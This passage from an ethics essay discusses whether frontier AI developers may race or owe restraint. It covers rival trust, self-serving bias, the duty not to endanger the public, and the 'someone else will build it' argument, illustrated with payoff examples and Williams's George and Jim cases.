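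A developer can have good reasons to refuse a particular inspection, for example if it would expose the model to theft. But then it should suggest a safer one, such as having an outside evaluator confirm that a training run has stopped without revealing how the model works. A developer that rejects every form of inspection, and then says it can't trust rivals who won't trust it, is relying on a lack of trust that it helps to maintain.

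Developers also have an interest in thinking badly of their rivals, because a developer that expects the others to race is permitted to race too. In the example, if the evidence supports a confidence of 0.55 and A persuades itself that the figure is 0.5, that small error will lead A to race when it should restrain itself. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that working out what people would owe if everyone complied can help remove self-serving biases. A developer could write down what it thinks all five developers should do before it estimates how many of them will do it.

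A developer could also judge its rivals as it wants them to judge it. If A expects B to believe its promise to slow down, A shouldn't dismiss the same promise from B unless it can point to a difference in their records. It could also ask outsiders with no stake in the race for their estimates. These steps don't guarantee the right answer, but a developer that has taken none of them has little reason to be confident in its pessimism about its rivals.

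### The people outside the race

A developer has the same duties to people outside the race even when fairness no longer requires restraint. Suppose two delivery firms skip brake checks to save time. Neither has a right to complain about the other, because each would lose business by doing the checks alone, but a pedestrian hit by one of their vans still has a right to complain.

Murphy's limit on what people owe doesn't help the van's owner, because it applies to the duty to help, which people share and can divide. Kugelberg and Stemplowska contrast this with the duty not to harm others, which each person has individually. The adult at the pond didn't push the children in. But if a developer's own systems may cause the catastrophe, then by racing it puts people in danger and doesn't merely fail to rescue them. Rawls's proviso about cost doesn't cover the duty not to harm either.

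The duty not to endanger others can't forbid every risk, since even driving a van puts other people at some risk. How much it forbids depends on how great the risk is, what the people exposed to it stand to gain, and whether they have had any say. A developer that honestly and reasonably thinks its work adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster may be free to continue. It is much harder to see how a developer could justify adding several percentage points to the risk of human extinction by saying that its rivals do the same.

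Counting the public's losses also lowers the threshold. A developer's own q* might be 0.52 because it would lose 5 in a catastrophe. If giving weight to everyone else's losses raised that figure to 20, the threshold would fall to 0.14. The developer in the example, whose confidence is 0.4, is below the first threshold but well above the second, so it would then have enough confidence to restrain at once.

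### "Someone else will build it anyway"

The usual reply is that restraint by one developer would change nothing, or would hand the lead to someone less careful. These claims rest on different assumptions about the payoffs.

Lone restraint leaves the danger unchanged only if one racer is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that the risk is 15% if A and B both race and 10% if only B does. With C at 5, A still does better for itself by racing, at −0.325 against −0.5 for holding back. But to avoid that loss of 0.175, it adds 5 percentage points to the risk everyone else faces. A can no longer claim that its restraint would make no difference, though it would still be worse off for holding back.

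In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard (2003) thinks there can be a reason for restraint even if it would change nothing. Woodard discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a newly qualified chemist with a young family, whose only job offer is in chemical weapons research. If George refuses, another chemist will do the work just as well. Woodard thinks he should refuse, because refusing is his part in the best thing chemists could do together, which is to stop such research. The other chemists' unwillingness weakens this reason but does not remove it. Woodard disagrees here with Regan, who asks people to do their part only with those who are willing.

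Woodard's view does not require anyone to act recklessly as part of a plan that nobody else will follow, because the consequences still count and may outweigh the plan. In another of Williams's stories, Jim can save a group of prisoners only by shooting one of them himself, and Woodard thinks he should. George's refusal is easier to defend because it mostly hurts George himself. An engineer deciding whether to join a frontier lab may be in much the same position as George. A lab deciding whether to stop is in a position closer to Jim's if a worse lab would take its place.

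The claim about the less careful rival assumes that lone restraint increases the danger. Suppose developers A and B are equally likely to win the race, but a victory for A carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a victory for B carries 20%. The overall risk is 15% if both race and 20% if A drops out. Here A would endanger people by stopping, so the duty not to endanger them could favour racing.

But B may be careless partly because A is close behind. If B took more time once A had dropped out, and its risk fell to 12%, A's restraint would lower the overall risk from 15% to 12%. The argument therefore holds only if B would be nearly as reckless with nobody chasing it, and if A is right that it is the safer of the two. B may well believe the opposite. An assessment by outsiders who have seen inside both labs would be worth much more than either lab's opinion of itself.

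A developer that can show all this has a case against stopping alone. That case disappears if B stops too, as does Tan's saviour premium.
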